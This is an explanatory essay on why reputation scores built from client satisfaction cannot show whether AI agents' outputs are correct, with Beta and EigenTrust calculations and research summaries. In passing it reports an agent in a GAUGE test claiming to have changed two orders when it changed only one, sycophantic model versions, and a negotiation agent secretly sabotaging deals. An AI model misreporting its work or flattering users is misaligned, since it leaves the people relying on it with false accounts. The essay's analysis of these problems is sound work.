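# The limits of reputation-based trust when an agent's answers cannot be checked

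## How do reputation systems turn ratings into trust?

A reputation system collects ratings of past dealings and publishes a summary of them, so that strangers can decide whom to rely on. eBay made the idea familiar by having buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale and letting potential trading partners look up the results. In each dealing, a client gives a task to a provider, which does the task and receives a rating, usually from the client. The system computes a reputation score from the provider's past ratings, and later clients use these scores to choose among providers.

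Some providers are now AI agents rather than people or firms. These agents are programs built on large language models that accept a goal, plan the steps, and often hand some steps to other agents they find in a public directory. A client that meets an unfamiliar agent must decide whether to trust it, as an eBay buyer must with an unfamiliar seller. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists several recent proposals to solve this problem as eBay does, with registries and scores.

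### A shared record and a private decision

Reputation is the record that a community shares about an agent. Trust is one party's judgment about whether to depend on that agent. That party weighs the record together with its own experience and the stakes, so a reputation score is only one input. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, points out that one person can trust another because of a good reputation, or despite a bad one if private knowledge outweighs it.

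Jøsang further divides trust into "reliability trust", an estimate of how likely the other party is to perform, and "decision trust", a willingness to depend on that party in a given situation. In his example, people in a fire drill refuse to climb down an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. In a real fire they would use it, though they think it no more likely to hold. A reputation score can inform the estimate of reliability, but how high that estimate must be before a client acts on it depends on the job. A client might trust a provider to translate a lunch menu but not a contract.

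Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, found that AI agents could identify an untrustworthy partner without using that knowledge effectively. They ran series of negotiation games in which five language-model agents represented parties to a proposed project and one secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each game, the agents scored one another and carried the scores into the next. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but accurate scores did not significantly raise the rate of agreement until the researchers also told the agents how to use them, which raised it by up to 23 percentage points.

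Hu and colleagues describe a loop. A provider's behaviour shapes its reputation, which affects its credibility. Credibility supports trust, and trust leads clients to delegate new tasks, which produce new behaviour to rate. Ratings also bring rewards and penalties. A well-rated eBay seller can charge more, and Uber can remove a driver whose rating falls below a threshold. The whole loop depends on somebody assessing the work and rating it.

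### The Beta reputation system

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes one of the simplest ways to turn ratings into a score. It starts from a textbook problem in statistics, in which an observer has seen each of a process's two possible outcomes a certain number of times and wants to estimate how often the good one will occur in future.

The method keeps two numbers, alpha and beta, for each provider. Both start at 1. Each good rating adds 1 to alpha and each bad rating adds 1 to beta. The score is

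alpha / (alpha + beta),

or, with r good ratings and s bad ones, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A provider with no ratings therefore scores 1/2. After 8 good ratings and 2 bad ones, alpha is 9, beta is 3, and the score is 9/12 = 0.75. This is slightly lower than the share of good ratings, 0.8, because the starting values act like one extra good rating and one extra bad one. Their effect shrinks as ratings accumulate, so 80 good ratings and 20 bad ones give 81/102, or about 0.79.

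Alpha and beta also define a probability curve, the beta distribution, whose width shows how uncertain the estimate is. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 0.12 with 10 ratings and would be about 0.04 with 100 ratings in the same proportion. A client can therefore tell a short good record from a long one, even when the two providers' scores are close.

Jøsang and Ismail let a client split a rating for a partly satisfactory job, counting half a point as good and half as bad. Ratings of valuable transactions can carry more weight, and ratings from clients who themselves have poor reputations can carry less. They also add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the old counts each time a new rating comes in. At 0.9, even an endless run of good ratings never pushes r above 10, so the score levels off at 11/12, about 0.92, and a few bad ratings pull it down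 quickly. Hu and colleagues object that the Beta system assumes a provider's behaviour follows one fixed probability. That is true of the basic formula, but the forgetting factor helps the score adapt when behaviour changes, though only after clients have noticed the change and rated accordingly.

Jøsang and Ismail make the more important assumption when they move from the textbook problem, where the observer sees which outcome occurred, to commerce, where the evidence is client feedback. They acknowledge that this feedback is "not the same as statistical observations of a binary event", and they redefine r as a degree of satisfaction and s as a degree of dissatisfaction. They also say that the resulting score is a provider's reputation in the eyes of whoever supplied the ratings, and that no objective version of it exists. This is easy to forget once the score appears as a probability. A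 score of 0.75 estimates how often future clients will be satisfied. It estimates how often the provider will be right only to the extent that right answers satisfy clients and wrong ones dissatisfy them.

The Beta rule is still in use. In one version of their negotiation experiment, Sarker and colleagues had each language-model agent read the transcript of a finished game and count each counterpart's positive and negative actions, such as a compromise that another party confirmed or an unexplained reversal. The rule then turned these counts into trust. The calculation is exact, but the counts depend on how a language model interprets a conversation.

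### EigenTrust

The basic Beta system counts every client's rating equally, so dishonest participants in an open network can raise their scores by rating each other highly. EigenTrust weights each rating by the reputation of the participant who gave it, and calculates all the reputations together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it for file-sharing networks, in which users download files directly from one another's computers and malicious users answer requests with decoys (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

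Each participant first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with a given partner from its satisfactory ones. It replaces negative results with zero, then divides each result by the total, so that its trust in all its partners adds up to 1. Without that division, a malicious participant could hand its friends arbitrarily large numbers. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have dealt with one another as follows:

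| Client | Provider | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Difference | Share of client's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A | C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B | C | 1 | 3 | −2, so 0 | 0 |
| C | A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

Every agent starts with a score of 1/3 and passes all of it to the others according to the shares in the last column. A receives all of B's score and half of C's, which makes 0.5. B receives three quarters of A's and half of C's, about 0.417. C receives a quarter of A's, about 0.083. Repeating the step gives 0.458, 0.417 and 0.125. After some more rounds, the scores settle at 8/17 for A, 7/17 for B and 2/17 for C (roughly 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12).

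These scores are the fixed point, so another round of passing leaves them unchanged. For instance, A gets 7/17 from B and half of C's 2/17, which is 8/17 again. In matrix terms, each round multiplies the vector of scores by the transposed table of shares, and the final scores are the principal left eigenvector of the original table, which explains the name. Google's PageRank scores web pages by a closely related calculation.

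A group of colluders who trust only each other would keep any score that flowed in. Kamvar and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed fraction of the score in every round for a few participants known in advance to be honest, such as the network's founders. In their simulations, when 40% of the participants formed a malicious collective, about 87% of downloads were fakes if users picked sources at random, and about 10% if they picked by EigenTrust score.

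EigenTrust scores add up to 1 across the network, so they only rank participants against each other. If A's differences had been 300 and 100 instead of 3 and 1, its shares would be the same. C's equal trust in A and B could mean that both are excellent or that both are mediocre, as Kamvar and colleagues say of their own method, and B's zero for C could equally mean that the two had never dealt with each other. Unlike a Beta score, an EigenTrust score is not on the same scale as a provider's correctness rate (p), the share of its outputs that are correct.

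The method also relies on trust passing from one participant to another. Kamvar and colleagues reason that participants who supply genuine files are likely to rate honestly as well. Jøsang, writing about trust in general, separates trust in someone's recommendations from trust in their work. For example, Alice may trust Bob to recommend a car mechanic without trusting him to repair her car. The difference is small in file sharing, where supplying good files and giving good ratings both depend mostly on honesty. It grows when judging work takes expertise. A provider of flawless translations may have no idea whether a legal summary is right, but its rating of that summary would still count heavily.

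### What the word "satisfactory" takes for granted

Both systems start from the client's judgement of whether a transaction was satisfactory. This was reasonable for file sharing, because someone who asks for a song and gets noise, or a file that will not open, soon knows it. The EigenTrust simulations assume that downloaders can recognise a fake, drop its source and try others until they get a good copy. Jøsang states that reputation systems generally assume all members of a community would judge a service consistently. For example, listeners disagree about music, but everyone agrees that a file containing a virus is bad.

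The assumption has limits even in file sharing. Kamvar and colleagues consider an attacker who sends a genuine file 99 times and a virus-laden one the hundredth time, and they concede that EigenTrust does not address this case. The rare bad file barely affects the attacker's record, however much harm it does.

Economists classify goods by how well buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can assess by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality becomes clear only in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after receiving them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car owner who can see that a repaired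 car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the expensive new part. Passengers in a strange city have the same difficulty judging a taxi driver's route, as do patients judging a doctor's choice of treatment.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe two kinds of credence good. With the first, such as repairs, buyers do not know what they need but find out how well off the purchase leaves them. With the second, such as organic food or tuna from dolphin-friendly boats, buyers know what they want but cannot easily tell whether they got it. A legal summary usually belongs to the second kind, because the client wants a correct account of the clauses, and an incorrect one can look the same on the page.

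Ratings suit experience goods well, because past buyers have learned something that the next buyer cannot yet see. With credence goods, past buyers may know hardly more than the next one. Experiments offer some support for this distinction. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade a credence good in a laboratory under sixteen sets of rules. Requiring sellers to provide sufficient quality had a crucial effect on how well the market worked, while letting buyers recognise sellers they had met before had little effect. Dulleck and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation clearly helped in a market for an experience good. However, buyers in the credence-good market knew only about their own past dealings, not how sellers had treated others, so the experiment tested private memory more than a public rating system. On the other hand,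 those buyers could at least tell whether their problem had gone away.

A program can check some of the work that people give to AI agents. It can check a payment by looking in the account to see whether the right sum went to the right person, and it can check a software fix by running the tests. Each check produces an outcome label, which is a record, obtained independently of what the provider reports, that a particular output was correct or wrong. These labels can still be mistaken, since a test suite can miss a bug, but they don't depend on anyone's satisfaction. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) covers only tasks that a program can check, so it can treat each record as sound and address only the problem of having too few.

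Summaries, advice, research and analysis mostly have no such program. Someone competent could still produce a label, for example by reading a contract and comparing it with its summary. But that takes much of the labour the client hoped to save by delegating, so usually nobody does it.

### A fluent summary of the wrong obligations

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), which is mainly about the market that results when clients cannot tell good agents from bad, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical case. A planning agent is assembling a contract review and needs a summary of the indemnification clauses, which settle who must cover whose losses if something goes wrong. The planner finds an agent in a registry that advertises exactly this skill and gives it the task. A few seconds later the agent returns a clean, well-organised summary, and the planner puts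 it into the final document.

The summary is wrong. The provider runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes good legal prose but does not reliably track which party indemnifies which. A reader of the finished review might believe that the supplier will cover a loss that the reader's own company must bear.

Nothing in the exchange gave the planner a reason to look again. Ordinary software can handle an agent that crashes and sends no reply, one that runs past a time limit, or one that refuses, since a refusal is an honest signal that the client should look elsewhere. Here the planner received a confident error, a fluent, well-formed output that is wrong and gives no sign of doubt. Mittal calls this "confident-wrong" and stresses that it need not involve deceit. It differs somewhat from the case of the economists' crooked mechanic, who knows that the old part was fine. The agent that wrote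 the summary may have had no better information about its error than the planner did.

Both reputation systems then apply their formulas correctly and record the event as a success. Suppose the provider had the record from the Beta example, with 8 good ratings, 2 bad ones and a score of 0.75. Because the planner is satisfied, alpha rises from 9 to 10 and the score rises to 10/13, or 0.77. If an outcome label had supplied the rating instead, beta would have risen from 3 to 4 and the score would have dropped to 9/13, or 0.69. Under EigenTrust, the planner's count of satisfactory dealings with the provider goes up by one, which raises the provider's standing with the planner.

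The damage can grow when agents delegate in turn. In Mittal's longer version of the case, the planner asks one agent to extract the obligations from the contract, that agent passes the clause summaries to another, and the other calls on a third to resolve the cross-references. Suppose each is right 85% of the time when it has sound material to work from. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

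0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

With five such steps, the probability that the whole chain is right would fall to about 0.44. Independence is an idealisation, as Mittal says, because agents that share training data tend to fail on the same inputs. The three-agent chain would be right 85% of the time, the same as a single agent, if all three always failed on the same contracts, and only 55% of the time if their failures never overlapped. The calculation also assumes that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. If failures are independent, about 39 reviews in every 100 contain at least one wrong step, and each of those reviews adds a good rating to all three records if every client in the chain is satisfied with what it received.

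## What can satisfaction ratings reveal about correctness?

One approved error barely moves a score. The damage depends on how regularly clients approve errors. Let a be the probability that clients approve a provider's correct output, and b the probability that they approve a wrong one. Over many jobs, a share p of the outputs are correct, and clients approve a fraction a of those. The other 1 − p are wrong, and clients approve a fraction b of those. The long-run share of approvals is therefore

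s = ap + b(1 − p),

which is the same as b + (a − b)p. A provider that is never right still scores b, and one that is always right scores a. Correctness can only move the score between those two values.

As ratings accumulate, the Beta score converges to s, which equals p if a = 1 and b = 0. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) simulates this case. Its honest raters give correct answers full marks and wrong ones zero, so scores come within 0.017 of true accuracy on average. When clients cannot check the work, b is likely to be higher. In one test case from *GAUGE* (2026), a retail agent reported completing two changes to a simulated customer's orders, and every measure of satisfaction passed, although the agent had left one of the orders unchanged.

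### One score, many correctness rates

Suppose a registry shows that clients have approved 86% of a provider's work over a very long record. All of the following providers would produce that figure:

| Correctness rate (p) | Approval of correct outputs (a) | Approval of wrong outputs (b) | Approval share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
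| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0 | any value | 0.86 | 0.86 |

No statistical method can choose among these rows from the ratings alone. In statistical terms, p is not identified. If each output gets one rating and the ratings are independent, the probability of any particular record with r approvals in n jobs is sʳ(1 − s)ⁿ⁻ʳ. This probability depends on p, a and b only through s, so any given record is equally probable under every row.

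More ratings do not help a client judge correctness. After 1,000 ratings, the Beta curve has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so the client can be fairly sure that between 84% and 88% of future ratings will be approvals. This forecast of satisfaction is just as sound for the provider that is right 40% of the time.

A finer scale does not solve the problem either. If raters give one to five stars instead of a yes or no, correct and wrong outputs each have their own distribution of stars, but the record shows only the two combined. A provider with a quite different p could produce the same record if its correct and wrong answers both received that combined distribution. Several ratings of the same output provide extra information through their pattern of agreement, but using it requires assumptions about how the raters' mistakes are related.

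If we know how often users are satisfied with correct answers (a) and with incorrect ones (b), we can calculate the share of answers that are correct (p) from the overall satisfaction rate (s): p = (s − b)/(a − b). An audit, which is an expensive check of a sample of outputs, can provide estimates of a and b. Guessing them is a poor substitute, because an error in either can produce a larger error in p. For example, if s = 0.86 and a = 0.9, then p is 0.8 when b is 0.7, but 0.6 when b is 0.8.

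An upper limit on b gives a weaker assurance. Since a cannot exceed 1, p must be at least (s − limit)/(1 − limit). If clients approve at most 30% of wrong outputs, an approval share of 86% guarantees that at least 80% of outputs are correct. If clients might approve up to 70% of wrong outputs, the same share guarantees only that at least 53% are correct, and with no limit on b it guarantees nothing. A high score is good evidence of correctness only for someone who already has grounds to believe that clients catch errors.

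### A weak signal

Many clients only want to know which of two providers is better. If a and b are the same for both, and a is larger than b, then s rises with p and the ranking is eventually correct, though this can take a long time.

Take two providers that are right 80% and 60% of the time, a difference that any client would care about. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, their approval shares are

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86

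0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82.

A gap of 20 percentage points in correctness has become a gap of 4 points in approval. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of ratings that each provider needs before a test can reliably tell them apart:

n ≈ 7.85 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided test that wrongly announces a difference between equal providers 5% of the time and detects the real difference 80% of the time. For the two providers above, n is about 1,300. With outcome labels in place of ratings, the same formula gives about 80. The requirement climbs steeply as b approaches a:

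| Evidence (a = 0.9 for ratings) | Better provider's share | Worse provider's share | Number needed for each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80 |
| Ratings, b = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 220 |
| Ratings, b = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 420 |
| Ratings, b = 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1,300 |
| Ratings, b = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 4,400 |
| Ratings, b = 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 16,000 |
| Ratings, b = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | no number is enough |

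These figures are optimistic because they apply only if neither provider changes while the ratings come in. An agent whose operator replaces the underlying model every few months may never collect 1,300 ratings for any one version.

### When the worse provider scores higher

Nothing guarantees that the same a and b apply to every provider. They depend on the clients, and also on how the work looks. Imagine that one provider, call it the plain one, writes dry contract summaries and cites the clause behind each statement. A reader can look up the clause, so clients approve only 30% of its wrong summaries. A polished provider writes smooth prose with no citations, and clients approve 90% of everything it sends, right or wrong. The plain provider is right 80% of the time and the polished one 60%. In every 100 jobs, on average:

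| | Plain provider | Polished provider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 80 | 60 |
| Correct and approved | 72 | 54 |
| Wrong and approved | 6 | 36 |
| All approvals | 78 | 90 |

The polished provider scores 0.90 and the plain one 0.78. A client that follows the scores will choose the polished provider and get 36 unnoticed errors per 100 jobs instead of 6.

Collecting more ratings eventually helped in the weak-signal case, but here it makes the client more likely to choose the wrong provider. The polished provider has the higher score about 80% of the time with 20 ratings each, and about 99% with 100 ratings each. The standard deviations also shrink, so a client that sensibly distrusts short records will end up more confident in the wrong choice.

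The reversal can occur even when clients notice some of the polished provider's errors. If they still approve 90% of its correct work, it scores higher when they approve more than 60% of its wrong work. The example also suggests that ratings can discourage providers from citing clauses. Citations make a summary more useful, but they lower the provider's score by helping clients find the mistakes.

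### Filters and weights for raters

A common defence against unfair ratings in reputation systems is to discard those far from the majority's. This can remove malicious ratings and paid praise, provided that most raters are fair. But fair raters can make the same mistake, and if most of them do, the filter discards accurate ratings from those who don't.

Suppose a lawyer joins the polished provider's clients and checks each summary against its contract. The lawyer approves 90% of the correct summaries and 10% of the wrong ones, or 58% overall, while the other clients approve 90% of all summaries. Compared with the majority's ratings, the lawyer's look like those of a competitor trying to lower the provider's rating.

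Taking the majority verdict of several clients on each output has a similar effect. With nine raters, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the majority approves a correct output 99.9% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, so the gap between the two approval rates shrinks from 20 points to 10. If b were 0.3, the majority would approve only 10% of wrong outputs, and the gap would widen from 60 points to 90. The majority verdict therefore distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones better than a single rating does when most clients catch a given error, and worse when most miss it. The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it understates the problem if the same fluent wording misleads them all.

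In some systems, each client discounts raters whose reports do not match its own experience. This also fails to establish correctness, because the client's experience is a record of which answers it approved.

A further weakness of EigenTrust is that it uses one number both to rank providers and to weight their ratings of others. Suppose a client has hired the plain and polished providers 100 times each. Satisfactory dealings minus unsatisfactory ones come to 56 for the plain provider (78 − 22) and 80 for the polished one (90 − 10), so the plain provider gets 41% of the client's trust in the two. With outcome labels, the scores would have been 60 and 20, and the plain provider would have received 75%. If this client's trust alone set the weights, the plain provider's ratings of other agents would count 0.7 times as much as the polished provider's, compared with three times as much under outcome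 labels.

If the plain provider is also the better judge, the bias spreads to agents that resemble neither provider. The plain provider seems likely to be the better judge for some tasks, since an agent that loses track of which party indemnifies which will probably not notice when another agent does the same. EigenTrust's few pre-trusted participants do not necessarily help, because the designers choose them for honesty rather than judgment. Even Xia and Wang, who work only with program-checked outcomes, acknowledge that raters' credibility matters again once the evidence includes assessments nobody can verify.

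### Effort that clients cannot see

So far p has been a fixed property of a provider. Operators also choose it, for instance by paying for a better model or for a second pass over each contract, and a reputation system should make that expense worthwhile. Economists study this incentive with repeated games. A standard example appears in Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. One long-lived provider meets a new client in each period. The provider chooses whether to work carefully, the client chooses between a premium and a basic service, and neither sees the other's choice first. The provider's payoff comes first in each cell:

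| | Client buys premium | Client buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Provider works carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Provider cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period, the provider does better by cutting corners, whatever the client buys. The client expects this and buys the basic option, so the provider earns 1. If the provider could commit to careful work, it would earn 2.

Now repeat the game, with later clients seeing past ratings but not past effort. Write H for the approval share under careful work and L for the share under corner-cutting. If everyone knows that the provider is purely self-interested, the most that a very patient provider can earn per period in equilibrium is the larger of 1 and

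2 − (1 − H)/(H − L).

The deduction arises because even careful work gets some bad ratings, and clients must react to them or the provider would have no reason to take care. Suppose careful work is right 95% of the time and careless work 60%. With outcome labels, H is 0.95, L is 0.6 and the provider can earn up to 1.86. With ratings at a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, H is 0.89, L is 0.82 and the formula gives 0.43, so the provider can earn at most 1, which is no more than it would earn if nobody kept a record.

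In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed how a provider can overcome this limit. Suppose clients believe there is some chance, however small, that the provider is a dependable type that always works carefully. A self-interested provider can then imitate that type. The theorem implies that, for any payoff below 2, a sufficiently patient provider earns at least that much in every Nash equilibrium (a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own).

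The general result requires that the observed outcomes statistically identify the provider's strategy, meaning that different ways of behaving produce different distributions of outcomes. Then, for almost all payoffs, the provider's equilibrium payoff converges to what it could get by publicly committing to its best strategy. In the model of ratings, H − L equals (a − b) times the difference effort makes to correctness, so any gap between a and b satisfies the condition, though a small gap requires a great deal of patience. If a = b, careful and careless work produce identical records. Clients can then reasonably buy basic whatever they see, and the provider's guaranteed payoff falls to 0. That is what it gets by working carefully for clients who buy basic, and it could get more by cutting corners.

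Clients must also know how to interpret the ratings, because the result can fail if they are uncertain about a and b, even when the two differ. Deb and Ishii (2024), in *Reputation Building under Uncertain Monitoring*, give an example in which ratings are either strict or lenient and only the provider knows which. Under strict ratings, good work earns a good signal 3/4 of the time and bad work 1/4 of the time. Under lenient ratings, the figures are 4/5 and 3/4. A record with 75% good signals could therefore come from good work rated strictly or bad work rated leniently. If clients initially consider the dependable type unlikely enough, there is an equilibrium in which they never buy and the self-interested provider never makes an effort, however patient it is. Buying is also a bad bargain in the example's lenient case, but Deb and Ishii say a similar failure is easy to construct without that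 feature.

Reputation can work again if providers can take costly actions, perhaps submitting to an independent audit, that help clients learn which kind of ratings they are seeing. Taking these actions only at the start is generally not enough. The theorem relies on the possibility that some providers keep repeating them at growing intervals.

A small mistake about the ratings can be as damaging as open uncertainty. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers clients who expect slightly too much of the dependable type. In the numbers above, careful work wins 89% approval. Suppose clients believe that a dependable provider would win 90%. No amount of effort produces 90%, so they attribute a long record at 89% to a self-interested provider having a good run. Vong proves that, however small the mistake, the benefit of reputation then vanishes and the provider's payoff falls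 to the limit for a provider known to be self-interested. If the provider can reach the expected rate, some version of the benefit survives.

Publishing a provider's outputs as well as its ratings may not reveal whether the outputs are correct. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, study cases in which later clients see everything a provider did but not the circumstances it was responding to. Suppose half of all contracts contain a dangerous clause. A reviewer that flags half of all contracts at random then issues warnings as often as a careful reviewer that flags only the dangerous ones, and the bound from 1992 may guarantee nothing useful.

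Luo and Wolitzky also prove that a patient provider can still secure the full benefit if, given how clients respond, the honest strategy is strictly better for it than any other strategy that produces the same frequency of warnings. In a broad class of communication games, it can be enough that lying makes the provider slightly worse off. This result helps with a provider that knows the right answer and might misreport it, but much less with confident errors, because an agent that has misread the contract isn't lying.

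### How reputations fade

Even an informative signal may support a reputation only for a time. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove that reputations fade under these conditions:

- One long-lived provider, with a fixed discount factor below 1 (the weight it gives to the next period's income relative to this period's), faces a new client in each period. Clients see past signals and past clients' choices, but not the provider's actions.
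- Every signal has a positive probability, whatever the provider and client do.
- For each choice by the client, the provider's possible actions produce linearly independent distributions of signals. A long enough record therefore reveals any fixed mix of actions.
- The dependable type uses the same action, or the same random mix of actions, in every period. Clients have exactly one best reply to it, and the action and the reply together are not a Nash equilibrium of the single-period game.

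Then, in any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, if the provider is self-interested, clients' belief that it is the dependable type converges to zero with probability one.

This happens because a long record makes each new rating less important. Once clients have nearly settled on a belief, one lapse does almost no harm to the provider's reputation, so the provider begins to lapse. Many small lapses are statistically detectable, and clients eventually learn what kind of provider they are dealing with. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns the payoff that a very patient provider expects at the outset. Cripps and colleagues hold patience fixed and examine what happens as time passes. A provider can therefore do well for years and still lose its reputation.

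With two possible ratings and two levels of effort, linear independence means that H and L differ. When a = b, the condition fails and the theorem no longer applies, but only because clients' beliefs never move from where they started, so there is no reputation to fade.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if uncertainty about who the provider is keeps being renewed, for example because the provider's type can change over time. Clients of AI agents face much of this uncertainty, since an operator can swap the model behind a name overnight. It keeps recent ratings relevant, but the ratings are useful only if clients can learn something from them.

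### Errors that surface later

One objection is that clients eventually discover errors. For example, after a warehouse fire, lawyers might reread the indemnity clause and find that the agent's summary reversed its meaning. Mittal's proposed reputation scheme counts "a later contradiction" among the events that update an agent's record.

Late discovery can lower b, but only if three things happen. Someone must discover the error, trace it to the provider and enter it in the record. Hu and colleagues list similar requirements for any reputation system, including outcomes that people can credibly attribute to the rated party and consequences that feed back into its record. If late entries turn approvals into disapprovals, the new approval rate for wrong outputs is

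b × (1 − chance of discovery × chance of tracing × chance of recording),

where each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. Start from b = 0.7. If each step succeeds half the time, the record corrects only one approved error in eight, and b falls to 0.61. Telling apart the providers that are right 80% and 60% of the time would then take about 720 ratings each, down from 1,300. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, b falls to 0.19 and about 160 ratings are enough.

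Tracing an error is hard when agents delegate to one another. The company that relied on the contract review may know only the planner that assembled it. The wrong clause could have come from any of several agents further down the chain, and some of them may no longer exist.

Correcting an old rating can also have almost no effect on a provider's score. With Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor set at 0.9, a rating that 50 others have followed keeps about 0.5% of its original weight. The registry could instead enter the discovery as a new rating with full weight. That would penalize the provider properly, but the new rating might describe a model that the operator replaced long ago. Either way, the mistaken approvals will have attracted clients before the error was discovered.

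Some errors are also easier to discover than others. A wrong delivery date comes to light within weeks, while a wrong indemnity may stay hidden unless a loss occurs. The plain provider's citations, which help clients catch errors at once, also help anyone who investigates later. Suppose half of the plain provider's approved errors are eventually corrected in the record, and none of the polished provider's. The plain provider's score then falls from 0.78 to 0.75, while the polished provider's stays at 0.90. The two would be ranked correctly only if more than 42% of the polished provider's approved errors were also corrected.

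## Do people and AI judges mark down answers that are plausible but wrong?

The plain and polished providers and their approval rates are hypothetical. To measure real approval rates, researchers have to show raters some work that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. Several studies from 2026 did this or something close to it, some with human raters and others with AI judges, which are language models that read a record of an agent's work and decide whether it succeeded. A client that is itself an agent, like the planner in Mittal's contract review, would have to rate work in much the same way as these judges.

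### Correct answers, invented answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 adults in the United States each rate an AI system's responses to 18 questions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that targets common misconceptions, and covered subjects such as health, law and finance. For each question the researchers prepared a correct answer and an invented one in the same format, and verified that the invented one was false. Four of the five groups also received refusals, which made up 2 or 4 of the 18 responses. Some refusals were a single bare sentence, while others added a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information. Participants scored each response from 1 to 5, with these average results across the groups:

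| Response | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.75 to 3.78 | 3.86 to 3.98 |
| Invented answer | 2.97 to 3.09 | 3.05 to 3.16 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 responses | 1.91 | not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 responses | 1.41 | not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.23 to 1.24 | not asked |

Participants did mark down the invented answers, by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of a point on both scales. Jøsang and Ismail's system accepts partly good ratings, so a registry could convert these scores into fractions, with 1 counting as 0 and 5 as 1. Correct answers would then average about 0.70 and invented ones about 0.49. The formula for s still holds if a and b stand for these averages instead of probabilities. The gap is about 0.2, as it was in the example with 0.9 and 0.7.

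Clients of real agents may find errors harder to spot than the participants did. Most adults know something about health or money and can compare an answer with what they already believe. Someone who orders a summary of a contract they have not read has much less to compare it with. But the participants had no stake in the answers, and a client about to sign the contract might check the summary more carefully.

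The refusals did much worse than the invented answers, even though participants could tell that the invented answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Participants also did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions than when it never refused. Yet when Nahar and colleagues asked about refusals in general, the same people mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, with an average of 4.12 out of 5.

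At the end of the session, participants also rated the system overall on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a registry that collects only overall ratings might record no penalty for refusing, while one that collects a rating after every job would record the penalty in full.

### Accuracy and agreement

An accurate provider sometimes has to tell clients that they are mistaken. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied how willingness to disagree affects ratings. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. Two sycophantic versions were told to agree with users and validate them, one mildly and the other strongly. A baseline version received no such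 instructions.

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a large set of neutral exam questions, so the instructions had little effect on the model's knowledge. They differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to TruthfulQA questions. By the end of these exchanges, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

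In the first of two randomised studies, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. The objective version had the lowest satisfaction ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5 compared with 4.41 for the baseline. After statistical adjustment, its ratings were 0.47 to 0.64 points lower than those of each other version. People also trusted it less than they trusted the baseline.

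Naveed and Fain's study supports the conclusion that instructions that help a model resist a mistaken user can also make it less popular. It does not show that people preferred false answers, because the rated conversations were about the working week, which is a matter of opinion, and the study measured accuracy only in the benchmark tests. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and its readiness to disagree, so either could have lowered the ratings. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline.

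The second study came closer to teaching and measured how much users' writing improved. Its 198 participants drafted emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Another language model graded the drafts without knowing which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 of a point on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions. On this fairly easy task, the objective version's greater reliability under pressure did not measurably benefit users.

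### Claims of success after a failure

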